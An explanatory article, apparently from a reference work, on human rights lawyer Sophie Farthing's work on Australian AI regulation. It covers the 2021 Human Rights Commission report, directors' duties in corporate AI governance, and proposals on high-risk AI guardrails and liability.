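# Sophie Farthing on corporate AI governance and Australian AI regulation

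## Sophie Farthing's career and the human rights approach to AI

Sophie Farthing is a human rights lawyer who works on the law and policy of artificial intelligence (AI) in Australia. From 2017 to 2021 she ran the Australian Human Rights Commission's Human Rights and Technology Project. She then joined the Human Technology Institute (HTI) at the University of Technology Sydney, where she became head of the Policy Lab. Her published work, most of it written with colleagues, deals with the duties of companies and governments whose AI systems affect people. It covers who should answer for AI inside a company, which uses need extra legal controls, and what a person can do about a decision that a computer made or shaped. It uses international human rights law to decide what counts as harm.

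### Career and present post

Farthing studied law and social work at the University of New South Wales, qualified as a solicitor in 2006 and took a master's degree in human rights law at the London School of Economics. According to the University of Technology Sydney's profile page, *Sophie Farthing*, she then worked for Baroness Hale, a UK Supreme Court judge, in 2009 and 2010, was a policy officer at Liberty, the British civil liberties organisation, until 2013, and worked from 2014 to 2017 at the Public Interest Advocacy Centre, a Sydney legal centre now called the Justice and Equity Centre. The page gives her title under Baroness Hale as "judicial assistant", while the International Institute of Communications' *Sophie Farthing* gives it as "research assistant".

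Edward Santow, her co-author on much of her later work, had also run that centre. At HTI's launch, Santow (2022) described clients of the centre, some as young as 12, whom New South Wales police had placed on a list of likely offenders. The police drew up the list with an algorithm trained on the state's criminal justice data. More than half of the children on it were Aboriginal, in a state where fewer than 3% of people are Indigenous. Santow later became Australia's Human Rights Commissioner, and Farthing joined the Commission as senior policy adviser in April 2017. The technology project began with the two of them and Lauren Perry, then Santow's assistant. In a Human Technology Institute (2025) staff profile, Perry recalled that all three initially knew very little about the subject.

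Her title at HTI varies between profiles. The university's undated page lists her as "Responsible Technology Program Lead". HTI called her head of the Policy Lab in April 2025, and *Sophie Farthing*, a speaker page for the 2025 summit of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the same title. Head of the Policy Lab is therefore her most recent dated title. She also belongs to the expert group advising the Commission on neurotechnology, devices that read or alter activity in the nervous system.

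Santow and Nicholas Davis founded the Human Technology Institute (HTI) in 2022 and now lead it with Sally Cripps, who directs its technology work, and Adam Berry, a deputy director. HTI divides its work among three labs: the Skills Lab trains people to buy and oversee AI, the Tools Lab makes practical aids for organisations, and the Policy Lab develops proposals for new law and policy with outside partners. HTI belongs to a public university and says it partners with governments, civil society and companies, but it does not name its funders in its general description of itself. It also has close links to government. Santow sat on the temporary expert group that advised the federal industry department on high-risk AI, and HTI made submissions to the same department.

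Farthing was one of six people who signed the Commission's 2021 report, along with John Howell, Katerina Lecchi, Zoe Paleologos, Phoebe Saintilan and Santow. The Commission took responsibility for every view in it. She is also a named author of HTI's 2023 and 2024 submissions to the federal government on AI regulation, the second with Perry, Sarah Sacher and Santow. She contributed to *The State of AI Governance in Australia*, HTI's study of how companies manage AI, but is not one of its authors. Positions that HTI published without her name are not evidence of her own views.

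### The 2021 Final Report

The Commission is a statutory body, independent of the government, that promotes and protects human rights. Its technology project ran for about three years and included two rounds of national consultation, with written submissions, expert interviews, and roundtables for industry, civil society, academics and officials. A reference group of twelve outside experts reviewed the work. Four partners contributed expertise and some resources: the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, the legal publisher LexisNexis, and the University of Technology Sydney, which became HTI's home the year after the report came out.

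The Commission also paid for a poll of 1,058 adults in July 2020. When a government decision was automated, 88% wanted reasons, 87% wanted a right of appeal and 85% wanted to know that a computer had decided. People readily support protections when they have to give up nothing in return, so figures like these show approval more than priority. In a separate survey by the federal privacy regulator, 82% wanted a right to human review "even if this costs the organisation money", though respondents were not asked to bear that cost themselves.

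The Attorney-General tabled *Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021) in Parliament in May 2021. Farthing, Howell and colleagues focused on "AI-informed decision making", which covers decisions that AI materially assisted and that have a legal or similarly significant effect on an individual, such as the refusal of a loan or a welfare payment. They set aside artificial general intelligence, AI able to match people across a wide range of mental tasks, as largely theoretical. The report predates the spread of general-purpose chatbots, and its scheme fits them poorly because one model can be used in thousands of different decisions or in none. The 2024 HTI submission has a separate section on general-purpose AI.

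Farthing, Howell and colleagues, in *Human Rights and Technology Final Report • Summary* (2021), set out all 38 recommendations, fifteen of them on accessible technology for people with disability, such as captioning and audio description. On AI, they wanted a law requiring federal agencies to assess the human rights impact of a system before using it to make administrative decisions. Agencies would have to tell the people affected when AI had played a material part in a decision, and those people could take the decision to an independent tribunal. Companies would have to give the same notice and would by default be liable for decisions they made with AI. Farthing and her colleagues also wanted a right to sue for serious invasions of privacy, and a pause on high-risk uses of facial recognition until legislation was in place.

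The full report's executive summary and formal recommendations differ on opaque systems. According to the executive summary, legislation should prohibit companies from using "black box" AI, meaning AI whose workings nobody can explain, to make decisions. None of the 38 recommendations includes this ban. Under the milder Recommendation 13, if a court or regulator orders a company to produce information and the company cannot because its technology makes this difficult, the court or regulator may draw an adverse inference about how the company reached its decision. A company could therefore keep using an opaque system if it accepted that risk.

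The best-known proposal was for an AI Safety Commissioner, who would have trained existing regulators, monitored trends, advised Parliament and issued guidance to business and government. The listed functions included no power to fine or prosecute. The office would have been independent of government by statute, and could have been a new body or part of an existing one. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin called the whole package "reasonably moderate" compared with some rules then being discussed overseas.

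By 2026 the government had adopted little of the Australian Human Rights Commission's 2021 report. The Commission's fact sheet *Technology* (2026) records a new statutory tort (a right to sue) for serious invasion of privacy. This matches Recommendation 21, though the Commission did not credit its report for the reform. It thought the government's new AI Safety Institute might do part of the proposed commissioner's job, depending on the institute's design. It also noted that the government had consulted on an AI Act with binding rules for risky uses, but then chose in its 2025 National AI Plan to rely on existing law. The Commission still listed carrying out the 2021 recommendations as a priority.

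### Human rights as a list of harms

Governments often say they will regulate AI according to risk, but that doesn't specify which harms count. Farthing, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, pointed out that "risk of harm" has no settled legal meaning, and that people disagree about which harms it covers and how to weigh them. To settle which harms count, they proposed using the definition of human rights in an Australian statute, the Human Rights (Parliamentary Scrutiny) Act 2011, which refers to the main human rights treaties Australia has joined. A harm would be defined first as an infringement of one of those rights, such as privacy, equality, health, social security, a fair trial or free expression. Developers (the organisations that build AI systems), deployers (those that put them to use) and regulators would work from the same list, and a company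 operating in several countries would find much of it familiar.

The list matters more in Australia than it would elsewhere, because Australia has no federal Human Rights Act. Joining a treaty binds the country under international law, but does not by itself give anyone a claim in an Australian court. The 2011 Act helps Parliament check proposed laws against human rights, but nobody can sue under it. A person harmed by an AI system has to find another law that covers the case, such as discrimination or privacy law, or a state charter like Victoria's. Several organisations told the Commission during its consultation that a national charter would protect people best. Writing the list of rights into AI legislation would be a narrower substitute, because it would cover only the systems subject to that legislation.

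### The proportionality test

Human rights law uses a proportionality test to decide when interfering with a right is lawful. Banning every interference would be unworkable, since police searches and credit checks both interfere with privacy. The 2024 submission proposed the proportionality test as the way to balance all the risks and benefits of an AI system.

A few rights are absolute, meaning that no purpose can justify limiting them. The standard examples are freedom from torture and slavery. The 2024 paper adds the right to life, which is less precise than the treaty it relies on, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids only the "arbitrary" taking of life. Limits on other rights must have a basis in law and then pass a three-step test.

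1. Legitimate purpose. Whoever limits the right must be pursuing a lawful aim. The range is wide, and commercial aims can qualify.
2. Rational connection. There must be reasons and evidence for thinking that the measure will achieve the aim.
3. Necessity. The measure must go no further than the aim requires. This depends on whether a less intrusive means is reasonably available, how serious the interference is, what safeguards and avenues of complaint exist, and whether the burden falls more heavily on people already at risk.

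The submission gives the example of a supermarket that uses an AI tool to match customers' faces to their social media profiles, and builds a database of their shopping habits without permission. The submission does not apply the steps to this example, but doing so shows how they work. The supermarket's conduct affects the right to privacy. Learning what customers buy is a lawful commercial aim, and the tool may well achieve it, so the supermarket could pass the first two steps. It fails on necessity, because a loyalty card that shoppers choose to carry would provide much of the same information. The tool captures the face of everyone who walks in, including children, and people who do not know about the database cannot complain about it. If the supermarket enrolled only customers who had signed up, and deleted all other images immediately, it would interfere less with privacy and the conclusion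 might change.

The submission compares this with a hospital tool that manages stationery. The tool does not limit anyone's rights, so there is nothing to weigh, even though a hospital sounds like a riskier place for AI than a supermarket.

The test is harder to apply to companies, as the example also shows. Courts developed it mainly to control governments, which are supposed to act for public purposes. If profit counts as a legitimate purpose, nearly every product passes the first step, and the result depends almost entirely on necessity. The treaties bind states. The responsibility of companies rests instead on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, an agreed international standard that is not legally binding. An Australian statute that applied the list of rights to developers and deployers would close that gap.

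### Technology-neutral and technology-specific law

Technology-neutral law applies whatever technology a person uses. For example, an employer who rejects applicants because of their race breaks discrimination law whether a manager or a computer program sorted the applications. Technology-specific law, such as aviation law, targets a particular technology. Most Australian law is technology-neutral, and in 2021 and again in 2024 Farthing endorsed the view that such law should be the main response to AI.

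The 2021 authors gave three reasons for regulating outcomes instead of AI itself. First, AI has so many uses that general rules are unlikely to suit them all. Second, the term is too vague for precise drafting. Third, people are affected by a decision rather than the technique used to make it, so a law that prescribes a technique can block a better one with no benefit. The authors made exceptions for uses that seriously threaten human rights, the main example being biometric surveillance.

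This line is harder to maintain in practice. Farthing and colleagues warned in 2021 against creating legal rights that depend on whether a decision involved AI. Yet their proposed duty to notify people applies only when a decision did involve AI, so it would need a workable legal definition of AI. By 2024 the government had proposed a plainly technology-specific scheme of mandatory guardrails, consisting of ten legal duties for developers and deployers of high-risk AI. Farthing and colleagues took no position on whether the government had struck the right balance between the two kinds of law. They tried to improve the proposed scheme, and suggested adopting a major jurisdiction's definition of AI, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act. Adopting an existing definition addresses much of the 2021 concern about drafting, but not the other two reasons.

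### Are rights too vague to guide engineers?

The main objection to building AI rules on human rights is that rights are too open-ended to tell an engineer or a firm what to do. A right to equality does not specify how far a system's error rates may differ between men and women. Computer scientists have their own measures of fairness, but there are many of them. The 2021 report cites a conference paper by Arvind Narayanan with "Twenty-one Fairness Definitions" in its title. The report treats this variety as a reason to rely on human rights law, and cautions against opening a new debate about fairness when that law already contains requirements that states have accepted. In 2024 the authors added that courts and other authorities had been interpreting these rights for decades, so an engineer who asks what "privacy" covers can consult a large body of decisions.

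That reply holds for the meaning of each right but is weaker on the weighing. The necessity step depends on how serious an interference is and whether a less intrusive means is reasonably available, and a past ruling settles those questions only for the facts of its own case. A product team with a new system has to answer them again, usually without legal training. Australian firms would also have fewer local rulings to rely on, because without a federal Human Rights Act, much of the case law comes from other countries.

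The 2024 submission concedes part of this. It says even conscientious companies are likely to make mistakes in deciding whether their own systems are high risk, because the decision requires so much judgment. It recommends official guidance and a way for companies to have an independent body check their assessment. The proposal depends heavily on those additions, because a company with only the list of rights would know which harms to look for but would still have to decide for itself how much interference with a right is too much.

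## Company boards and their responsibility for AI

A list of human rights can show a company which harms to look for, but someone inside the company still has to look for them. Corporate AI governance assigns this work. It determines who may approve an AI system, who checks how it performs, who is accountable for its mistakes, and what the board of directors is told about it. Discussions of it often fail to distinguish between three things that have different legal consequences.

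A company can be liable to outsiders. For example, if a bank's lending software unlawfully disadvantages women, a woman who was refused a loan has a claim against the bank. Directors owe their duties to the company, so the woman generally cannot sue them for breaching those duties. The company can, and so can the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the corporate regulator. ASIC can ask a court to fine a director or ban them from managing companies. No law requires a company to write an AI strategy or adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Both are good practice, but a company that follows the standard can still discriminate.

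### The 2023 study

Lauren Solomon and Nicholas Davis wrote *The State of AI Governance in Australia*, with contributions from Farthing, and the Human Technology Institute (HTI) published it on 31 May 2023. HTI's short account of the project, *Advancing AI Corporate Governance in Australia*, describes surveys, structured interviews and workshops with more than 300 company directors and executives between December 2022 and April 2023. ChatGPT had come out on 30 November 2022, so the results describe companies when generative AI was only starting to spread. Almost two-thirds of organisations were using AI or actively planning to. The most common uses were customer service, marketing and sales, clerical work, human resources, and product development.

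Davis presented the findings two days after publication, in the Human Technology Institute (HTI) webinar *The human implications of corporate use of AI* (2023). Only about 10% of the people HTI had surveyed or spoken to had an AI strategy, or a general strategy that mentioned AI. About 268 people had answered the survey, and roughly two-thirds of those whose organisations already used AI had no system for governing it. Some of Australia's biggest corporations recorded their AI risks in a spreadsheet. Many organisations relied on what Davis called "guru-led governance", where everyone asks one knowledgeable colleague whether a project should go ahead. Directors and executives repeatedly said their organisations lacked strategic expertise in AI, and they knew little about the AI in services they bought from other firms.

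HTI does not describe its participants as a random sample, and Davis said the leaders it engaged came from organisations that used AI or planned to. The two-thirds figure is therefore a poor estimate of AI use across Australian businesses, most of which are very small. The finding of weak controls is more reliable, because companies with no interest in AI governance are unlikely to do it better than those that joined a study of it. Still, each person answered for a whole organisation and may not have known what went on there. About half the people Davis spoke to who used generative AI at work had not told their bosses. The interviews are good evidence of how governance goes wrong, but they cannot show how many companies record their AI risks in a spreadsheet, or whether those companies do more harm than others.

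The Minderoo Foundation supported the project, and HTI's advisory partners were the software company Atlassian, the consulting firm KPMG and the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. All three partners had an interest in the subject because they sell products or services to companies that are adopting AI.

Farthing chaired the webinar and put questions to Davis, including some from the audience. Davis made the detailed argument about company directors, and Farthing said little about their duties herself. Her most substantial remark was that Robodebt, the unlawful Australian scheme that used automated income averaging to raise debts against welfare recipients, was "less about machine learning and more about oversight". The remark supports HTI's focus on governance, because the calculation behind Robodebt was simple and people in authority let it continue.

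### Later surveys

The Governance Institute of Australia's *2025 AI Deployment and Governance Survey Report* (2025) drew on 344 respondents from organisations of many sizes. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation used AI. Almost half had received no AI training, and 64% said their organisation had yet to offer any. Of those who answered a question about return on investment, 93% could not effectively measure AI's return. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the difference between two-thirds and nine-tenths does not measure growth in AI use. In both surveys, companies had started using AI before preparing their staff or leaders for it.

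Large companies can be much further along with AI. The Commonwealth Bank told the Governance Institute that it ran more than 2,000 machine-learning models and had separate training for leaders, technical teams and other staff. Some businesses were taking old software offline because suppliers had added AI features they could not switch off. The Institute argued that small firms cannot give the same assurances as large ones, and that government might have to regulate the design of AI products instead. Its sponsors included Diligent, which sells software to boards.

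More recent evidence comes from company documents. For a lecture on directors and AI, Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, had the public reporting of the 21 largest listed companies checked in April 2026. Bell (2026), in *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, found that reporting on AI governance was not yet standard among them, and that annual reports often mentioned AI only in general terms. This check avoids the problem of executives describing their own firms, though a company may have good controls it does not publish. Australian boards do not seem unusual. Bell also cites a 2025 PwC survey of 638 US directors, in which 35% said their boards had made AI part of their oversight.

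### The advice to boards

Solomon and Davis recommended that companies acquire strategic expertise in AI, write a strategy that states how much risk they will accept, and build a governance system suited to AI. They also recommended training frontline staff to recognise when one customer's complaint may point to an error affecting many. Boards themselves had asked for a strategy more often than anything else.

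In 2024 the Human Technology Institute (HTI) and the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), the directors' professional body, produced three guides based on this work. The first, *A Director's Introduction to AI*, tells directors that they are ultimately responsible for overseeing risk across the organisation, including risk from AI. It advises them to take a broad view of what counts as AI, and lists terms that may indicate its use, such as "predictive analytics" and "process automation". It also says boards should make sure the organisation has processes to identify and prevent harm to vulnerable people, and warns that a company can fall behind by not using AI.

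*A Director's Guide to AI Governance* is for directors who do not know where their organisation uses AI, what to ask management about it, or how to judge the answers. There is a checklist for small companies and not-for-profits. A later AICD article, *AI governance*, lists questions that include who owns each system, who is responsible for its outputs and what audit trail exists. Most of this advice is about procedure. It helps a board find out how its company uses AI, but leaves the board to decide which uses are acceptable.

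### The argument from directors' duties

None of these guides is legally binding. The argument that directors must govern AI has four steps, and Davis set out most of them at the webinar.

1. Existing law already applies to harms caused by AI, so a company that causes them can face claims and penalties.
2. Many of these harms are foreseeable.
3. Section 180 of the Corporations Act 2001 requires directors to act with care and diligence, which includes overseeing foreseeable risks to the company.
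4. A director who does nothing to govern AI can therefore breach that duty.

Existing law covers many of the harms AI can cause, but not all. AICD and the Human Technology Institute list privacy, consumer protection, intellectual property, cyber security, discrimination, duty of care, and work health and safety as areas of law that apply to AI. Davis gave the example of Trivago, a hotel comparison site whose algorithm misled consumers. But he also described a shop that photographs every number plate in its car park and matches the plates to store cards. The system works as intended, and Davis said the law did not really cover whether the shop needed to do this. If a harmful practice is lawful, the company mainly risks its reputation, and the case against its directors is weaker.

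Whether a board could have foreseen a problem depends on the system. Many people have warned that hiring software can discriminate, so a board could hardly say it didn't see that coming. A rare fault deep inside a purchased product is harder to foresee. Directors have only a partial defence if they say nobody told them the company was using AI. Bell cites *Daniels v Anderson*, a 1995 New South Wales appeal, for the principle that directors who shut their eyes to misconduct cannot then claim they had no duty to look.

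The hardest part of the argument is how much directors have to oversee. Section 180 holds directors to what a reasonable person would do as a director of a company in the same circumstances, so a bank with thousands of models needs more oversight than a café with a booking chatbot. In the 2020 appeal *Cassimatis*, a judge counted the company's actual and potential breaches of the law among those circumstances. Courts also weigh the likelihood and seriousness of the harm against the benefits of the conduct and the burden of preventing the harm, so directors are not liable every time their company breaks the law.

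In *ASIC v Bekier*, decided in March 2026, Justice Lee held that directors must take reasonable steps to put themselves in a position to guide and monitor management. Non-executive directors, who sit on the board but do not manage the company, need not take part in daily operations. They may rely on managers unless they know, or with ordinary care should have known, of facts that make this unreasonable. But they cannot leave an important matter that is the board's responsibility entirely to managers. Bell said it "might be argued" that a company's use of AI in making decisions is now such a matter. He was tentative because the law does not specifically require boards to approve AI systems, as it does financial statements. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the court expected directors to understand the financial statements they approved.

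Directors can also rely on the business judgment rule, in section 180(2). It protects a director who makes a decision in good faith and for a proper purpose, has no material personal interest in it, and is informed to the extent they reasonably believe appropriate. The director must also rationally believe that the decision is in the company's best interests, though the reasoning behind that belief need only be arguable. A board that studied a risky AI system and approved it may therefore be protected even if the system fails badly. But the rule covers only decisions. In *ASIC v Rich* (2009), the court said that a director who neglected safeguards without considering what they should be had made no business judgment. A board that never discussed AI therefore has less protection under the rule than one that did, even if the latter chose badly.

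Section 189 presumes that a director acted reasonably in relying on information or advice from certain people, including employees and professional advisers whom the director reasonably believes to be competent. The director must act in good faith and assess the advice independently. Bell thought the section poorly suited to AI-generated advice, because the adviser must be a person and a director may have no way to assess an opaque system's reasoning. Relying on a human specialist who has tested the system protects a director better, though the director may need grounds for believing that the specialist uses AI competently. A board also cannot delegate its powers to an AI system, because the Act allows delegation only to people.

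### What the courts have decided

When Bell spoke in May 2026, no Australian court had found a director in breach of section 180 for failing to govern a company's AI. He called *Bekier* the first Australian judgment to reflect on directors' use of AI, but the case concerned how Star Entertainment, a casino company, had handled serious money-laundering risks. According to Better Boards' *AI in the Boardroom* (2026), Justice Lee found that the former chief executive and the former chief legal and risk officer had breached their duties, and cleared all seven non-executive directors. The result did not depend on his comments about AI, which concerned directors who use it to prepare for meetings. *Directors' duties* (Wilson, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2026) notes that the decision is a trial judgment, so an appeal court could take a different view. The outcome suggests that a serious failure by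 management does not automatically make the whole board liable.

Bell went further than the cases do. He said it was clear that directors must closely understand AI's limitations and risks, including in the company's operations, and have systems to reduce those risks. He left open whether a director with only a basic knowledge of AI would breach section 180, explaining that a sitting judge may later have to decide such questions. His lecture does not bind any court, and most of it concerned directors' own use of AI, but it is useful evidence of how a senior judge approaches the duty.

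Voluntary guidance may also affect what courts expect of directors. Justice Lee cited an AICD report on directors' use of AI, and Bell described the AICD's publications as perhaps the most useful guidance available. If judges consult such material to work out what a reasonable director would do, it could help set the legal standard.

### A board buys a hiring tool

Suppose a retailer buys a tool that scores job applications. The developer trained it on past hiring records, and it gives lower scores to people with gaps in their work history, many of whom are women who took time off to raise children. An applicant rejected because of a low score may have a discrimination claim against the retailer. The retailer cannot assume that buying the tool removes its responsibility.

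Whether the directors breached their duty depends on what they knew and did. In one version of the story, the board asks management where the company uses AI and learns about the tool before it goes live. The directors ask who is responsible for it, whether anyone has tested it on Australian applicants, and how a rejected applicant can have a person review the decision. They commission an independent test, question the specialist about the results, and approve the tool on condition that managers report back after six months. If the test missed the problem, the directors have a good case under both the reliance provision and the business judgment rule. Their case would be weaker if they had relied only on the developer's sales material, because it is not obviously professional advice and the developer has an interest in selling the tool.

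In another version, the human resources team buys the tool as an upgrade to its existing software and never tells the board. The directors made no decision, so the business judgment rule does not protect them. They could still argue that they were entitled to leave recruitment software to management. A court would have to decide whether reasonable directors of a retailer that size would have asked about AI, and no Australian case settles that question. The directors are in a much worse position if managers report a run of complaints from women and the board does nothing, because the complaints give them a specific reason to inquire.

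The applicants might never discover why they were rejected. At the Human Technology Institute webinar, Davis credited Solomon with distinguishing harm to a person, which may be irreversible, from risk to an organisation, which people often express as a financial cost. Section 180 mainly concerns risk to the organisation. If nobody complains and no regulator investigates, the retailer may lose very little even though hundreds of women miss the chance of a job. Directors' duties would then give the board only a weak reason to fix the tool, and would not compensate the women.

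## Defining high-risk AI and deciding who is liable for harm

A woman rejected by a faulty hiring tool has to base any claim on something other than directors' duties. What she can recover depends on the law that binds the retailer that used the tool and the developer that built it. Farthing and colleagues at the Human Technology Institute (HTI) made submissions on that law to the federal industry department in August 2023, when the government had only a discussion paper, and in October 2024, after it had proposed a scheme.

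### The 2023 submission

Farthing wrote the first submission with Nicholas Davis and Edward Santow. Farthing and colleagues made six recommendations to the government:

1. Write a national regulatory strategy for AI, with technology-neutral law as the default.
2. Take stock of earlier official reviews and give priority to the reforms they had proposed.
3. Look for gaps in existing law, starting where AI could do the most harm.
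4. Set up an independent AI Commissioner to advise government, regulators and business.
5. Develop an assurance framework for companies, which would give them a structured way to assess an AI system and show outsiders that they control its risks.
6. Pass an Australian AI Act.

The AI Act they wanted was limited, so it did not contradict the first recommendation. It would define key terms for use in other laws, such as what counts as "reasons" for a decision that AI informed, establish the Commissioner, and let the minister make detailed rules. They advised against copying the structure and text of the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, because they did not want one statute to try to contain every legal obligation about AI. They still wanted Australians to have protection equivalent to Europeans'. Most of that protection would have had to come from reforms to other laws, so parity depended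 on Parliament passing them.

They favoured technology-neutral law partly because they thought it already worked. General consumer law had produced a $44.7 million penalty against Trivago, whose customers had overpaid for hotels by $38 million. They wanted the government to work out how existing laws apply to AI, then fill any gaps with more technology-neutral law. If the problem was weak enforcement, they thought regulators and courts should fix it. They saw technology-specific law as a last resort, although they thought facial recognition already needed it.

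Some of this advice could have brought HTI work. The submission suggested that HTI could carry out the stocktake, and advertised HTI's experience in building assurance frameworks. It also disclosed that two of its authors had been responsible for the 2021 proposal for an AI Safety Commissioner, which was almost identical to the submission's fourth recommendation.

### The government's ten guardrails

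In January 2024 the government published an interim response to its consultation. It accepted that existing law did not adequately protect people from harm by AI, and promised to consider stronger rules for high-risk uses. The Human Technology Institute (2024) welcomed this as a first step, but noted that the government had not yet outlined any substantive change to the law. That September the industry minister, Ed Husic, opened a consultation on ten mandatory guardrails. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) gave people four weeks to respond.

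Farthing, Lauren Perry, Sarah Sacher and Santow replied on the last day, 4 October. They again preferred technology-neutral law as the main response, this time because it copes better with changing technology. They assumed the government would go ahead with the guardrails and advised on how to draft them, without judging its overall mix of reforms. But later in the submission they wrote that separate reforms to privacy, copyright, consumer and administrative law would not be enough to deal with high-risk AI, and that they favoured guardrails legislation built on existing law.

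### Which systems count as high-risk

The guardrails would apply only to high-risk AI, so the definition determines which organisations have new duties. One way to define high-risk AI is with a fixed list of uses. A list that includes healthcare but omits retail would apply all ten guardrails to a hospital's stationery tool and none to a supermarket's face-matching tool. Farthing and her co-authors also expected fierce argument over where each category ends, and thought some companies would misdescribe what their systems were for.

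They preferred to weigh several factors. The setting would be one of them, and work, law enforcement and critical infrastructure would all point towards high risk. They added administrative decisions by government to the department's list of such settings. An assessor would also consider:

- the likely effect on human rights, as a federal statute already lists them
- risks to health, safety, money and property
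- whether the system has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person
- harm to particular groups, or to the economy, society, the environment, the rule of law or democracy
- public benefits
- how severe, widespread and likely each effect is.

The retailer's hiring tool would almost certainly qualify as high-risk, because it operates in employment, can keep someone from getting a job, and disadvantages women as a group. Harder cases are less predictable because the submission doesn't weight the factors or set a threshold. Companies would most need the independent check on their own assessments in those cases. The submission also proposes letting a minister declare a technology high-risk, or prohibit it, if it restricts human rights without justification.

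The submission would count a system's benefits, as well as human oversight and other safeguards, when deciding whether it is high-risk, which could let dangerous systems escape the guardrails. A tool that diagnoses cancer may have enormous benefits, which are a reason to allow it, but its developer should still have to test it. A company with good safeguards might be exempt from the guardrails, and would then have no legal duty to keep those safeguards. Parliament could avoid both problems by applying the guardrails according to the harm a system could cause without safeguards. Benefits and safeguards would then affect only what the company must do.

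In November 2024, a Senate committee on AI recommended a compromise in the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024). The compromise combined a definition based on principles with a non-exhaustive list of high-risk uses. This would give companies certainty about the obvious cases and still cover less obvious ones such as the supermarket. The committee also wanted the list to include general-purpose models such as large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Farthing and her co-authors had not reached a view on those models.

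### What the guardrails would require

The submission endorsed three of the ten guardrails outright, including the one on audits, though it called for much more detail on that one. It sought changes or additions to the other seven.

| Proposed guardrail | Response of Farthing and colleagues |
|---|---|
| 1. Publish an accountability process | Train all staff who use high-risk systems |
| 2. Manage risks | Allow for separate processes if a system has several uses |
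| 3. Protect systems and manage data | Make deployers check that the developer handled data lawfully |
| 4. Test and monitor systems | Developers test first; deployers test again if they alter the system or change its use |
| 5. Enable human oversight | Require expertise or training for the people who oversee a system |
| 6. Tell people about AI | Explain significant decisions and how to get a human review |
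| 7. Let people challenge outcomes | Support internal complaints with access to regulators and courts |
| 8. Share information with other firms in the supply chain | Endorsed |
| 9. Keep records | Endorsed |
| 10. Assess and certify compliance | Endorsed, with outside auditors for most systems and the regulator for the riskiest |

The sixth guardrail would matter most to the rejected applicant, because without it she might never learn that a computer had scored her. The tenth was the least ready, since no Australian industry had much experience of auditing AI. The authors warned that when a 2021 New York City law required bias audits of hiring algorithms, companies sidestepped the requirement or failed to publish audits with poor results.

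They also proposed a guardrail requiring a plan for retiring a system safely. A company that shut down a health-monitoring app, for example, would have to delete personal data from its back-ups, keep the records it needed, and warn customers who had paid for the service. They thought the government should look further at a second guardrail, an emergency "kill switch", but did not recommend one. They worried that a kill switch is useful only once a system has become dangerous, which earlier testing and oversight should have prevented.

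The other addition was a duty to consult people a system may affect, including First Nations people. Consultation was the only significant element of the government's voluntary AI standard missing from the mandatory guardrails. The authors wanted to make it compulsory for government and asked ministers to consider a similar duty for business. They were more cautious about business because proper consultation takes time and money, and rushed consultation can exploit the people it is supposed to help.

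They opposed a blanket exemption for defence and national security bodies, which use AI for surveillance and weapons. Such a body would have to ask an independent authority for an exemption in each case, much as police apply for a warrant. Their main precedent was federal work safety law, under which the Chief of the Defence Force can declare that particular provisions do not apply, such as the duty to report deaths immediately during overseas operations. This shows that a safety law can cover the military without applying in full. But the Chief makes the declaration with a minister's approval, so this process is much less independent than the one they proposed.

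### From a breach to a remedy

The submission set out a way to enforce the guardrails. Developers and deployers would first have to take reasonable steps to comply. Australian work safety law has a similar test, under which an organisation must do what it can unless doing less is reasonable. A bank would therefore have to do more than a small shop, and neither would breach the law merely because its system made a mistake.

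A person harmed by an AI system may not know whom to sue, because the system may contain parts from several companies and an outsider can rarely tell which of them caused a fault. The authors repeated the Australian Human Rights Commission's 2021 proposal for a rebuttable presumption of liability. The deployer would be liable by default for unjustified harm from a system it used to make significant decisions about people. If it could show that someone else was responsible, such as the developer, that party would be liable instead. The injured person would not have to identify which company was responsible, but would still have to show that the harm was unjustified. The authors did not explain what should happen if the developer was bankrupt or beyond the reach of Australian courts.

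A regulator would investigate breaches, after a complaint or on its own initiative, and could order an organisation to fix a problem or pay a penalty. The authors left open whether the regulator should be a new body, an existing one, several regulators that each cover one industry, or an industry ombudsman. They thought criminal penalties would be excessive except for very serious defiance of an order from a regulator or court.

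Finally, a piggy-back provision would help people who already have a legal claim. In the submission's example, a bank agrees to extend credit to a small business, Company X, if it passes a credit assessment. The bank uses an AI tool that is very accurate for companies with turnover above $10 million but often wrong about small ones. Nobody has tested the tool as the fourth guardrail requires. The tool rejects Company X, which loses a lot of money and sues the bank for failing to use the care and skill of a prudent banker. The piggy-back provision would let Company X use the lack of testing to support its claim.

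The precedent, section 39(1) of Victoria's human rights charter, works differently from the example. Under the charter, a person who can already challenge a public authority's decision as unlawful may add a breach of the charter as a further ground, and that ground may be enough to win. In the example, Company X would use the bank's breach only as evidence of carelessness, and a court could still find that the bank had been careful enough. Company X could probably argue that failing to test was careless even without the new provision. How much a piggy-back provision adds therefore depends on whether Parliament makes a breach a further ground for a claim or only evidence of carelessness.

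Farthing and her co-authors had reservations about going further and creating a new right to sue for any breach of the guardrails. The guardrails mostly prescribe procedures, and a company can skip one without hurting anyone, so people might sue without having suffered any harm that a court could compensate. That is a good reason to make claimants prove harm, but a new right could include that condition. Under the piggy-back provision, a person whose injury falls outside every existing law gets no remedy and can only complain to the regulator, however badly the company behaved.

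### Two foreign models that failed

The government had suggested amending existing laws one by one, passing a framework law that worked through them, or passing a separate AI Act for the whole economy. The authors thought either of the last two would be acceptable. If the government chose a separate Act, they wanted it closer to Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act than to the EU's AI Act, because the Canadian bill was simpler. They also cited the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive to show that their presumption was not entirely new.

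Neither proposal became law. The Canadian bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and the next month the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive. The directive was only a loose precedent for the Australian proposal. It would have let courts presume that a defendant's proven fault had caused an AI system's output, whereas the Australian proposal would presume that the deployer was the right defendant. The failures weaken the argument that Australia would be joining an international trend, but they don't show that either idea works badly, since neither was tried.

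### Costs and existing law

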